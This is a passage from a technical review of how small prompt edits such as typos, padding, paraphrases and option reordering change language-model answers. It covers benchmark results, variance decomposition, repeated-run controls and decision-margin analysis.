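| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and the larger models did only slightly better than the small ones. Padding lowered scores by anywhere from under 1 point to over 21. Paraphrases barely lowered any model's score except GPT-5's.

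It would be risky to conclude from GPT-5's row that the model handles paraphrases worse than an 8-billion-parameter model does. Even without edits, GPT-5 scored below Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model that reached 75.7%, possibly because GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. It then lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding. It lost that much even when the edit only added spaces around punctuation, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by just 0.2 points. Such similar losses across edits suggest a common cause, though it is unclear from the data what that cause is. The paraphrase loss also varied greatly between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for that loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

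Some pairs of edits also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45 points, and the size of the loss depended on which edit came first.

### Splitting the variance

A model's answers vary in correctness because some questions are harder than others, and because the model can answer the same question correctly under one version of the prompt and incorrectly under another. *Brittlebench* separates these two sources of variation using the law of total variance, a standard result from statistics.

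| | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Question 2 | right | right | wrong | right | 0.75 |
| Question 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *m* be the overall accuracy. Because *Y*² equals *Y*, the total variance is *m* − *m*². Adding and subtracting the average of *p*² splits it in two:

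*m* − *m*² = (average of *p*² − *m*²) + (*m* − average of *p*²)

The first bracket is the variance of *p* between questions, which reflects differences in item difficulty. The second is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance between versions of the same question. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds nothing to the second bracket.

In the example, *m* is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The average of *p*² is (1 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 0) / 4 = 0.40625, which gives an item component of 0.15625. The prompt component is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0) / 4 = 0.09375. The prompt share is therefore 0.09375 / 0.25 = 37.5%, even though accuracy is 50% in every column.

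Doubling the prompt component gives the probability that the model answers one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly, if the two versions are drawn at random and independently.

Romanou and colleagues added up both components over all six benchmarks before dividing. The prompt share was roughly half for most of the open models and somewhat over a quarter for the commercial ones.

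Prompt edits can account for half the variance even when few answers change. For example, a model might always get 990 of 1,000 questions right and get each of the other ten right under half the prompt versions. Its accuracy is 99.5%, the total variance is about 0.005, and the prompt share is 50%, although only one question in a hundred ever flips. On a benchmark where accuracy is 50%, the same share would mean that two random versions disagree on a quarter of the questions. Readers therefore need the total variance as well as the share to know how often answers change.

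The full derivation has a third component, for differences between runs of an identical prompt, but estimating it requires more than one run per version. Suppose a model gets some question right in half of all runs, whatever the wording. With one run per version, that question's row will mix right and wrong answers just as a prompt-sensitive question's does. The calculation attributes this variation to the prompt, so the prompt share is an upper bound.

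However, the share can understate how often answers change, because it excludes changes from one wrong option to another. It also depends on the chosen edits, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

### Lost decisions and disturbed letters

Romanou and colleagues told the models to put their answer letter inside a pair of answer tags, and the harness read only the text between the tags. An unreadable reply counted as wrong, so the prompt component includes expression and scoring failures as well as changed decisions.

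Padding seems to have disrupted this step in Llama 3.1 8B. With solved examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut its accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%. If the readable answers were no worse than guesses, at most 43% of the replies (10.7 / 25) contained one. With five options per question, the limit would be 53%. So probably around half the replies or more had no letter that the harness could find.

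The paraphrase results support the same conclusion. If the model's understanding of the question were fragile, paraphrases should do more harm than padding, because they change the question's words and padding doesn't. Yet all three kinds of paraphrase slightly raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, while adding quotation marks to prompts without solved examples lowered it by 21.6 points. GPT-4o may have made some questions easier by rewriting them in plainer English, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

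The programming results show an expression failure that was not a scoring error. On HumanEval, where models complete short programs, word-level edits lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damage in the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" with a space inside a variable name. The intended logic was often intact, but the program would not run, so a user would have received useless code.

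On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points. Romanou and colleagues interpret the Qwen drop as unstable reasoning. Qwen's unedited score makes this doubtful, because Verma measured about 90% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark with two of his three scoring programs. The *Brittlebench* setup may therefore have missed many correct answers even before the padding was added.

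Typos lowered accuracy by a similar amount in models of all sizes. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added more typos, whereas extra padding had irregular effects.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether the location of a misspelling matters. They used school mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swapping neighbouring letters in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy across four open models by 21.0 points, while swapping them in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5. The difference suggests that the models lost information they needed, because misspellings that mainly disturbed the form of the reply should do so wherever they occur.

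Some of that information may have been lost to human readers too. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem and its answer. In ordinary GSM8K problems that the models had solved before the edit, the answer became wrong 77% of the time when a swap hit a number and 33% of the time otherwise. The swaps that hit numbers were not harmless edits. The 33% is still high, but these were models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Brittlebench* avoids changing problems in this way by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

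The type of corruption also matters. Fillers such as "um" lengthen a prompt without breaking up its words, and they barely changed accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with fillers, and to 56.9% with swapped letters. For Llama 3.3 70B, character errors like those scanners make split words into even more tokens than letter swaps did but lowered accuracy much less, though that test used only 100 questions per condition. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model has encountered scanning errors before and can interpret the resulting pieces.

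*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) includes an example of both a format failure and a changed answer. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and wheezing, and asks for a diagnosis in a structured format with fixed field names. The model first gives the correct diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, it keeps the diagnosis but uses the wrong field names, so a program expecting the original format might reject a correct reply. After a change to the sentence structure, it incorrectly diagnoses pulmonary edema.

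Alkaeed's study is weak as a measurement. It uses 100 samples and old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. For GPT-3.5, the rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 94.2% when sentence structure changed, and the rate of following the format instructions fell from 98.9% to 93.3%. The study defines the first rate by whether a response is valid, not whether it is correct, but its worked example counts the wrong diagnosis as a failure. One of the suggested synonym swaps also replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument.

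### Flips without answer letters

Letters and answer tags can't explain a flip if the model never writes any. Tran collected twelve such cases from ARC-Challenge, using likelihood scoring. The edits changed only the question, and the answer options stayed identical down to the byte. In each case, a correct answer became wrong:

| Edit | Question after the edit | First choice before | First choice after |
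|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "Whaft best describeSS skin?" | flexible | brittle |
| Doubled spaces | "Which of these objects is opaque?", with some spaces doubled | a brick wall | stained glass windows |
| Confused words | "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" | wind | snow |

In these flips, the model's ranking of the options changed. They cannot be extraction errors, because no program had to find a letter in a reply, and they cannot come from the model attaching the wrong letter to its choice. The ranking is only an indirect measure of the model's decision, since likelihoods also depend on wording. Tran also chose the examples by hand and did not show how far apart the top two options were.

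When Tran swapped easily confused words, about fifty answers changed, or about 4% of the benchmark's 1,172 questions. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, and doubled spaces by 0.3.

Faghih and colleagues avoided option lists by asking 13 models for free-form answers to factual and mathematical questions. They compared the label for each original question (correct, incorrect or not attempted, for the factual sets) with the most common label across its paraphrases. Up to 23% of questions changed label, depending on the model and benchmark, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy differed by no more than half a point between the original questions and the majority vote, even though 16.5% of the questions changed label.

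The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. Average accuracy was lower on the paraphrases than on the originals for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. That range is narrow given how widely the models differ in ability, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1. For most models, taking the majority answer across paraphrases recovered most of the loss. A few faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, since every model would be marked wrong on the same ones and the majority vote would discard those answers. Human annotators rejected a few per cent of the paraphrases, which may be enough to matter. However, Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking left their conclusions unchanged. Faulty paraphrases are also a less likely explanation for the highest rates of label change, which are several times the annotators' rejection rate.

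Tests that use ordinary rewording may also miss weaknesses that a deliberate search would find. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to write paraphrases that make another model answer wrongly, and counts a failure only if a judge accepts the new question as equivalent. The paraphrasing model trained against Qwen2.5-3B, but its paraphrases also caused wrong answers from GPT-5. Among questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, failure rates ranged from 4.5% to 25.3% across three datasets and two measures. These rates are estimates for deliberately hostile wording, not for typical use. Training of this kind will also tend to produce paraphrases that change the meaning in ways the judge misses.

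Rewording barely changes some behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asks models which of several problems they would deal with first. Two judges screened the rewordings and accepted 262, with changes such as replacing "deal with" with "attend to". None of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it chose one kind of answer. Individual answers could still have changed without shifting the overall rate, just as they can without changing total accuracy.

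### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons in writing has a chance to notice a typo and work out the intended word. To test whether this helps, Romanou and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning on the same questions, using three word-level edits: typos, deleted common words and extra spaces.

| Opus 4.5 | Original questions | Edited questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
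| Without written reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

Reasoning reduced the loss by 0.41 percentage points, or about four questions in a thousand. The difference is statistically reliable because the test covered tens of thousands of questions, but few users would notice it.

The starting accuracy of 92% is much higher than the 78.6% in the main results. This may be partly because this analysis leaves out every question for which the program could not extract an answer. It also appears to weight questions equally, while the main table weights benchmarks equally. The same three edits lowered Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results, almost twice the 2.79 points here. If the exclusions explain much of that gap, then a good part of Opus 4.5's word-level loss in the main table comes from answers the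 program could not extract.

Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the written reasoning without showing it the final answer. The edits lowered the grade by about two points out of 100, and correct answers tended to come with better reasoning. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the edit has not already damaged the reasoning. That is plausible, but hard questions could produce both poor reasoning and wrong answers, so the link between the two is weak evidence that poor reasoning causes wrong answers.

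A newer model showed the opposite pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four benchmarks, mistyping one letter in every tenth word. Average accuracy fell 9.3 points with reasoning switched off (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and 14.7 points with reasoning set to high (from 90.5% to 75.8%). They suggest that during a long chain of reasoning, the model builds on an early misreading instead of correcting it.

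The evidence for this claim is limited. Each average comes from 400 questions and has a standard error of about two points. The effect also varies by benchmark. Reasoning increased the loss from 6 to 23 points on HellaSwag but reduced it from 16 to 8 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. For GPT-4o, the average loss from mistyped letters was 5.25 points both with and without written reasoning. So reasoning doesn't reliably remove sensitivity to typos, but it is still unclear whether it increases that sensitivity.

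*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports more reassuring results on school mathematics. Golsefid built 4,473 test items of graded severity from 100 problems and ran them on four models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The harmless edits, unlike the letter swaps, had to leave every number intact. The stronger models handled paraphrases, spelling noise and layout changes well.

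But Golsefid's standard for failure is lenient. A model "collapses" when its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unedited prompts, so one that starts at 95% could drop to 76% without collapsing. The losses in *Brittlebench* for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are all much too small to count as collapses. All four models did collapse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, such as an order to disregard the task, but a person might reasonably hesitate over those too.

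### Reworded reasoning and changed answers

When a model writes out its reasoning, almost any edit will change some of the words, but most of those changes may not matter. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a small disturbance changes the wording, the reasoning and the final answer.

They start with the model's ordinary reply to a prompt, then delete each word of the prompt in turn and measure how much the deletion changes the probability of that reply. Starting with the most influential word, they ask the same model whether its reply depends on each one, and stop at the first word it labels irrelevant. Finally, they restore the full prompt, block that word's direct influence by setting its stored attention values to zero, and generate a new reply.

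For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this procedure found a word to suppress in 92% of questions. In those questions, the results were:

| Comparison of the two replies | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The reasoning changed in substance, according to an LLM judge | 29.4% |
| The final answer changed | 23.0% |
| …from wrong to right | 13.5% |
| …from right to wrong | 4.6% |

In about 70% of cases, the new reasoning used the same quantities and steps in different words, or did not change at all. Counting every change in the text would therefore greatly overstate the instability, while looking only at accuracy, which rose by a net 8.9 points, would understate it. The 23.0% of questions whose answers changed includes the 4.9% of all questions that went from one wrong answer to another, which *Brittlebench* would not count.

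These rates don't carry over directly to harmless edits. Jiang and colleagues chose the most influential word that met their condition, so a random word would probably have less effect. They also changed the model's internal state rather than the prompt. Some of the words they suppressed, such as "sentences" and "final", came from the instructions about how to reply. Weakening an instruction about length or layout could change the answer by letting the model write out more of its reasoning, or by making its reply easier to score. Neither effect would show that an irrelevant word in the question had steered the reasoning.

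## Repeated runs and the margin between answers

Chance alone can produce a large share of flips when a study runs each version of a prompt only once. Suppose a model that samples its answers picks A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, whatever the wording. Two runs then give different answers with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so the study would record a flip on almost half of such questions.

### Comparing batches of runs

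The remedy is to sample each version many times and compare the distributions of answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this with MedPerturb, a set of edited patient cases. For each of 100 cases and three tasks, it draws ten answers to the original prompt and ten to each of four edited versions. The null hypothesis for each edited version is that its ten answers and the original's ten are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels "original" and "edited" among the 20 answers would make no systematic difference.

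Suppose the original prompt gives A in eight runs out of ten and the edited prompt gives A in four. This gap could be due to chance. If the twelve A's and eight B's were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. Ten runs per prompt can establish only very large effects on a single question, so most of the evidence has to come from pooling many questions.

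In both models in the study, the "uncertain" and "colorful" edits changed answers by more than sampling noise on all three tasks. Comparing the edits with ordinary paraphrases was a stricter test, because some effects that exceeded the noise were indistinguishable from the effect of rewording the case. Noise also differed between the models, so an effect large enough to detect in one might be undetectable in the other.

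*JudgeSense* (2026) uses a simpler control. It measures how often a model acting as a judge gives the same verdict under two paraphrased prompts, then sends one prompt a second time without changing it. The result is the difference:

Δ = agreement between paraphrases − agreement between repeats

If a judge agrees with itself on 90% of repeats and 85% of paraphrases, Δ is 85 − 90 = −5 points. Without the repeats, a researcher would attribute all 15 points of disagreement to the wording. Repeating a single template measures the noise only for that template, and others may be noisier.

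Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, define a flip in a way that suits repeated runs. Their test, called FLIP-DECISION, samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the edited one, and records a flip if the most common answers differ. (They then ask the model to predict whether the edit would change its answer, which is the real subject of their paper.)

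In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the task is to find their combined weight, which is 623 pounds. The edited prompt adds a note that Alex's recorded weight is 497 pounds, one pound less than the calculated weight. In ten runs with the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 nine times, Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times and Claude Opus 4.7 three times. FLIP-DECISION therefore records a flip for the first two models but not for Opus. With a single run, Opus would have had about a 30% chance of being counted as a flip.

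The design is more useful here than the flip rates, because the note contradicts the rest of the problem and a person might reasonably follow it, so it is not a harmless edit. The other edits in the benchmark are also hints and instructions, such as a false statement that the correct answer is 42. In their comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues sampled only one answer per prompt to save money. They requested a temperature of 0, which makes decoding greedy, but the Anthropic and OpenAI reasoning models ran at 1 regardless, the ordinary setting for sampling. Some of the flips recorded for those models may therefore be due to chance.

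Taking the most common answer across repeated runs reduces chance flips, but how much it helps depends on how much more often the model gives one answer than another. The table gives the probability that two batches of runs on the same prompt have different most common answers when there are only two possible answers.

| How often the model gives its preferred answer | One run per batch | Most common of 5 | Most common of 25 |
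|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 75% | 38% | 19% | 1% |
| 60% | 48% | 43% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting across repeated runs almost eliminates accidental flips when the model clearly prefers one answer, but does little when the preference is weak. In one of their coding examples, Zeng and colleagues asked Opus 4.7 for a function that finds the largest item in a list, and it used an explicit loop in two of five runs. After they edited the prompt to ask for variables with names such as "for_" and "while_", it used one in all five. The most common behaviour flipped, but if the ten runs were divided at random into two groups of five, the seven loops would be split this unevenly one time in six.

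The solution is to add the control from *JudgeSense* to FLIP-DECISION. Comparing a second batch of runs on the original prompt with the first batch, using the same rule, shows how many flips to expect without an edit.

### Stable answers to two different requests

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on 127 genes whose activity might differ between two kinds of tissue, and asked each model to pick the 20 most likely to show a real difference. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and found almost no variation between runs, but a change of wording produced very different answers.

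| Model | Genes in common between the two wordings | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 of 20 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 of 20 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

The Jaccard index is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each model's answers to a single prompt barely varied, so chance can't explain Gemini's result.

The two wordings, however, describe different tasks. The first instructs the model to use both the size of the difference in activity and the statistical evidence for it. The second instructs it to rank primarily by size and to use the statistical evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst given both requests would probably return two different lists. Riasat acknowledges that the second wording may shift the task, but also describes the two prompts as semantically equivalent.

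Gemini may therefore have changed its list because it followed the instructions. Claude's perfect overlap is also weak evidence of robustness, because on another ranking prompt in the study, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. A fairer test would compare the first wording with the study's earlier ranking prompt, which has the same task wording and differs only in a few output rules.

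Riasat also set the temperature to zero, so the identical answers in all ten runs show that the decoding was repeatable, but not how close the second most likely answer was to the first.

### How far the scores must move

The margin measures how close the runner-up was. It also gives a simple guarantee. Let *s* be the score of the preferred option and *m* the margin, so that every other option scores at most *s* − *m*. Suppose an edit moves every option's score by less than *m*/2. Then:

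- the preferred option now scores more than *s* − *m*/2;
- every other option now scores less than (*s* − *m*) + *m*/2, which is also *s* − *m*/2.

The preferred option is still ahead, so the greedy answer cannot flip.

In the worked example from the first section, B led A by 4.0 to 3.6, so half the margin is 0.2. If an edit lowers B by 0.19 and raises A by 0.19, B still leads by 3.81 to 3.79. If both scores move by 0.21 instead, A leads by 3.81 to 3.79.

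An edit that moves every score by less than half the margin can't change the top-scoring answer, but a larger shift doesn't always change it. For example, raising every score by 3 has no effect on the answer, even when 3 is far more than half the margin, because only the differences between scores matter.

In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same step to a different disturbance, small random changes to a model's trained parameters. If no score moves by more than γ/2, the margin moves by at most γ. They call an answer "correct-but-fragile" when it is right but its margin is smaller than the chosen buffer γ. Accuracy counts such an answer the same as one with a larger margin. They set γ separately for each model and task because raw scores vary, and a margin of 0.4 may be narrow in one model and ordinary in another.

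When the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, repeated sampling is also *e*^*m* times as likely to return the option greedy decoding would pick as the runner-up, where *m* is the margin. A margin of 0.4 makes that option about 1.5 times as likely, and a margin of 4 about 55 times. If a commercial model's scores are unavailable, a researcher can estimate the margin from the answer counts. Eight A's and two B's, for example, suggest a margin of log(8/2) ≈ 1.4. For models that reason in writing, the counts are probably the better measure. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes its letter, so the margin at that token can be wide even if a second run would reach a different answer.

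Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given only age and education, for all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. They used 50 versions of the prompt, written by OpenAI's o3, and ran Llama at temperature 1. Llama's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary between yes and no.

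The model had earlier generated small changes to people's details that were meant to reverse its prediction, but many did not. Of those that failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions of the prompt.

Wording and sampling varied together in this test, so either could have caused the changes inside the band. Neither made much difference outside it. This is good evidence that answers flip mostly near the boundary on this task, but Mayne and colleagues chose the task because it has two inputs, which makes the boundary easy to draw. Most benchmark questions have no boundary that can be drawn this way.

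### Flips from arithmetic alone

A greedy answer can change even if the prompt stays the same. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the shape of the calculation, which changes with the number of other prompts in the same batch.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, both alone and in batches of 32. The most probable next token differed between the two at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%.

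| Gap between the top two tokens' logits | Steps | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 1,405 | 62 |
| 0.05 or more | 31,235 | 0 |

They also ran each text alone a second time. This control produced no flips, so batching must have caused the 62.

The size of the disturbance depends on how precisely the computer stores numbers. In a second test with the same number of steps, bfloat16, a coarse format that many models use, gave 320 flips, against 45 in the 16-bit format of the first test and none in the 32-bit format. Text length mattered less predictably. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 disturbed more than half of the steps, but batches of 32 disturbed none. At 512 tokens, no batch size had any effect. A control at one length can therefore miss noise that appears at another, and an edit that adds a token might change the order of the additions as well as the content of the prompt.

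In a long reply, one changed token can alter everything that follows. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a fine-tuned version of the model write solutions to GSM8K problems, the text of 53.8% of the solutions differed between batch sizes of 1 and 32, though many of those solutions may still have reached the same final answer.

Numerical noise is a poor explanation for most effects of prompt edits, though. It matters only when the top answers are nearly tied, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour wrong answers over right ones. In a study that uses greedy decoding, it could change some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but it could not produce the consistent losses in accuracy that word-level edits caused in *Brittlebench*.

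### Irrelevant text that moves the boundary

Some edits shift margins in a consistent direction, and averaging over more runs won't remove that shift. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about images. They asked each question with and without an unrelated passage after it, usually from Wikipedia, and compared the answers. Their margin is the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", so it is positive when "yes" is more likely.

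Across questions, the margin with the passage was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

*m*(with passage) ≈ *a* · *m*(without) + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05. The slope shrinks every margin by almost half, and the intercept pushes every answer towards no. The boundary between yes and no is where the new margin is zero, which corresponds to an original margin of −*b*/*a* = 1.05/0.55 ≈ 1.9.

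| Margin without the passage | Predicted margin with it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.60 | stays yes |
| 1.5 | −0.23 | flips from yes to no |
| −1.5 | −1.88 | stays no |

An original margin of 1.9 means that "yes" was almost seven times as likely as "no", but the passage makes the two answers about equally likely.

The margins shrank by more than scatter alone would explain. Scatter can produce a slope below 1, since extreme margins tend to be less extreme on a second measurement. But the correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.95, so scatter alone would have given a slope of about 0.95, and the observed slope was lower. Flips were most common among answers that started with small margins, as expected from the margin argument.

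The clearest sign of a systematic shift comes from Qwen2-VL-7B on MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning. When a line before the passage described it as a caption possibly related to the image, 42.0% of the model's answers flipped and the share of yes answers fell by 41.7 points, so almost every flip must have gone from yes to no. Without that line, only 4.3% of the answers flipped. The larger figure is weak evidence about harmless edits because the line suggested that the passage might matter.

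Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift. They estimated *a* and *b* on one set of questions, then subtracted *b* from the margins on other questions and divided by *a*. For LLaVA on POPE, this cut the flip rate from 16.6% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the 86.1% it scored without any passage. Values estimated on POPE also roughly halved the flips on three other benchmarks. In the study's main results, the same model's flip rate on POPE was only 2.3%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on details of the setup.

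Wang and colleagues suggest that the straight line comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens it has read. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding a passage reduces the weight on the image and the question. If the original input keeps a share λ, the new margin would be roughly λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times the margin the passage would produce by itself. For LLaVA, λ would be 0.55 and the passage's margin would be −1.05/0.45 ≈ −2.3.

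I find this account only partly convincing. If the passage stays the same, a smaller λ should come with a larger push towards no. But when the prompt described the passage as possibly relevant, the slope fell and the intercept stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues present the account as motivation for the straight line, not as a full causal explanation. Their tests also add whole passages, so a typo or a new option label may not shift margins in the same way.

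### A bound on the change in log probability

Liu and Chu approach the same problem from inside the model. The inequality in the first section comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log probability of the correct answer as a linear function near the original prompt's hidden state:

Δ log *p* ≈ ‖∇ log *p*‖ · ‖Δ*h*‖ · cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the direction in which the edit moves the hidden state and the direction in which the log probability rises fastest. Since cos θ lies between −1 and 1, leaving it out gives the largest possible change.

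Leaving out the angle between the gradient and the hidden state's movement also discards much of the information. Liu and Chu measured a distance of about 70 in the late layers of Llama3.2-3B. If the gradient has length 0.1, the bound is 7, which would allow the correct answer to become a thousand times less likely. But two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.02, so a movement in a random direction would produce a change of about 0.14. Edits don't move hidden states in random directions, so the true change could be larger than that, but the bound shows only that it is at most 7.

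The bound also covers the wrong quantity for predicting flips, because an edit can change the log probability of the correct letter without changing its margin over the other letters. Some of the 12 templates in the experiments end with "Answer:", which prompts the model for a letter. Others end after the last option, so the model may begin with a word such as "The" instead. All four letters then become less likely, but the margin may not change.

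Liu and Chu found that the log probabilities of correct and incorrect options changed by similar amounts. This would be expected if the log probabilities of the option letters rose and fell together, but the figures give only the size of each change, not its direction. The same difference between templates may help explain why, in their study, the choice of template accounted for more of the variation in the models' logits than the choice of question did.

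One reason to think that the bound matters in practice is that, within each family of models, those with a larger average bound switched between correct and incorrect answers more often when the template changed. This is weak evidence, because each family contained only two or three models.

The other is an experiment on hidden states in Qwen1.5-4B. Switching between prompts with the same meaning changed the log probability of the correct answer by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Liu and Chu then replaced one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model and ran the remaining layers as usual. The difference fell to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. They conclude that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

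However, replacing the hidden states at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ, so almost any model would show some such decline. The experiment confirms that the hidden states carry the effect, but it does not show whether the part responsible encodes the question, the layout or the expectation of a letter.

How far an edit moves the hidden states may still be a rough guide to how risky it is. In most of the models, typos moved them furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. *Brittlebench* likewise found that word-level edits did more damage than paraphrases in every model.

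### Near-ties and firm reversals

Suppose a model answers A in six of ten runs under the original prompt and in four of ten under a paraphrase. Even if many more runs confirmed the difference, the model would still have no firm answer under either prompt. If it instead answers A in all ten runs under the original prompt and B in all ten under the paraphrase, the paraphrase has reversed a firm answer. FLIP-DECISION counts each case as one flip, but the term "brittle decision" fits only the second.

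In the income task, flips near a tie seem to be just a side effect of forcing a choice, because age and education can't settle whether someone near the boundary earns more than $50,000. That explanation is less persuasive when the question has a known answer. If a model switches between Jupiter and Saturn when asked which planet has the most mass, its answer is unreliable, and a user who sees only one reply can't tell.

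How firm an answer appears also depends on the prompt used to measure it. LLaVA's "yes" at a margin of 1.9 looks reasonably secure until the prompt includes the irrelevant passage. The margin under one prompt is only one of several predictors of which answers fail after a rewrite. Repeated runs under several wordings would better measure how firm an answer is.

Training a model to have wider margins doesn't solve the problem either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned their small Qwen model to keep its top two tokens further apart. Batching then changed 128 tokens instead of 197, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. Some near-ties probably reflect real uncertainty, and training the model to favor one token more strongly doesn't give it the knowledge it lacks.

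When a model is close to a tie between answers, asking the same question several times will usually produce different ones, so the user can treat the answer as doubtful. If a prompt edit has firmly switched the model to another answer, every repeat gives that same answer, and the user would notice a problem only by rewording the question.

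## Reordering options and changing the answer format

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question does not change its meaning, unless one option refers to another, as "both A and B" does. Researchers can use reordering to tell whether a model is choosing an option for its content or its place in the list, whereas an answer that changes after a typo gives little indication of why it changed.

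### The permutation test

Suppose a researcher asks which planet has the most mass and rotates the four options so that each planet appears once under each letter. The table shows how four imaginary models might answer.

| Options A to D | Prefers Jupiter | Prefers Saturn | Prefers A | Torn between Saturn and Jupiter, takes whichever comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn, Jupiter, Neptune, Earth | B | A | A (Saturn) | A (Saturn) |
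| Earth, Saturn, Jupiter, Neptune | C | B | A (Earth) | B (Saturn) |
| Neptune, Earth, Saturn, Jupiter | D | C | A (Neptune) | C (Saturn) |
| Jupiter, Neptune, Earth, Saturn | A | D | A (Jupiter) | A (Jupiter) |

The model that always picks Jupiter gives a different letter each time, but its decision never changes, so a program has to convert the letters back into planets before it counts flips. The model that always picks Saturn is just as stable, but always wrong. The model that always picks A changes planet each time and gets the question right once, by accident. It may have a *position bias*, which favours a place in the list, or a *label bias*, which favours a symbol. Rotating the options can't distinguish between the two, because A always comes first.

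The torn model seems to prefer Saturn, but only because rotation puts Saturn ahead of Jupiter in three of the four orders. Running each order in reverse as well would reveal this, because Jupiter would be ahead of Saturn in three of the four reversed orders.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, summarise the test with two numbers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes across the rotations. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A question with a stable answer contributes one answer to every letter, so only questions that flip can make the overall shares uneven. It follows that:

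standard deviation of the letters' shares over all answers = flip rate × positional skew

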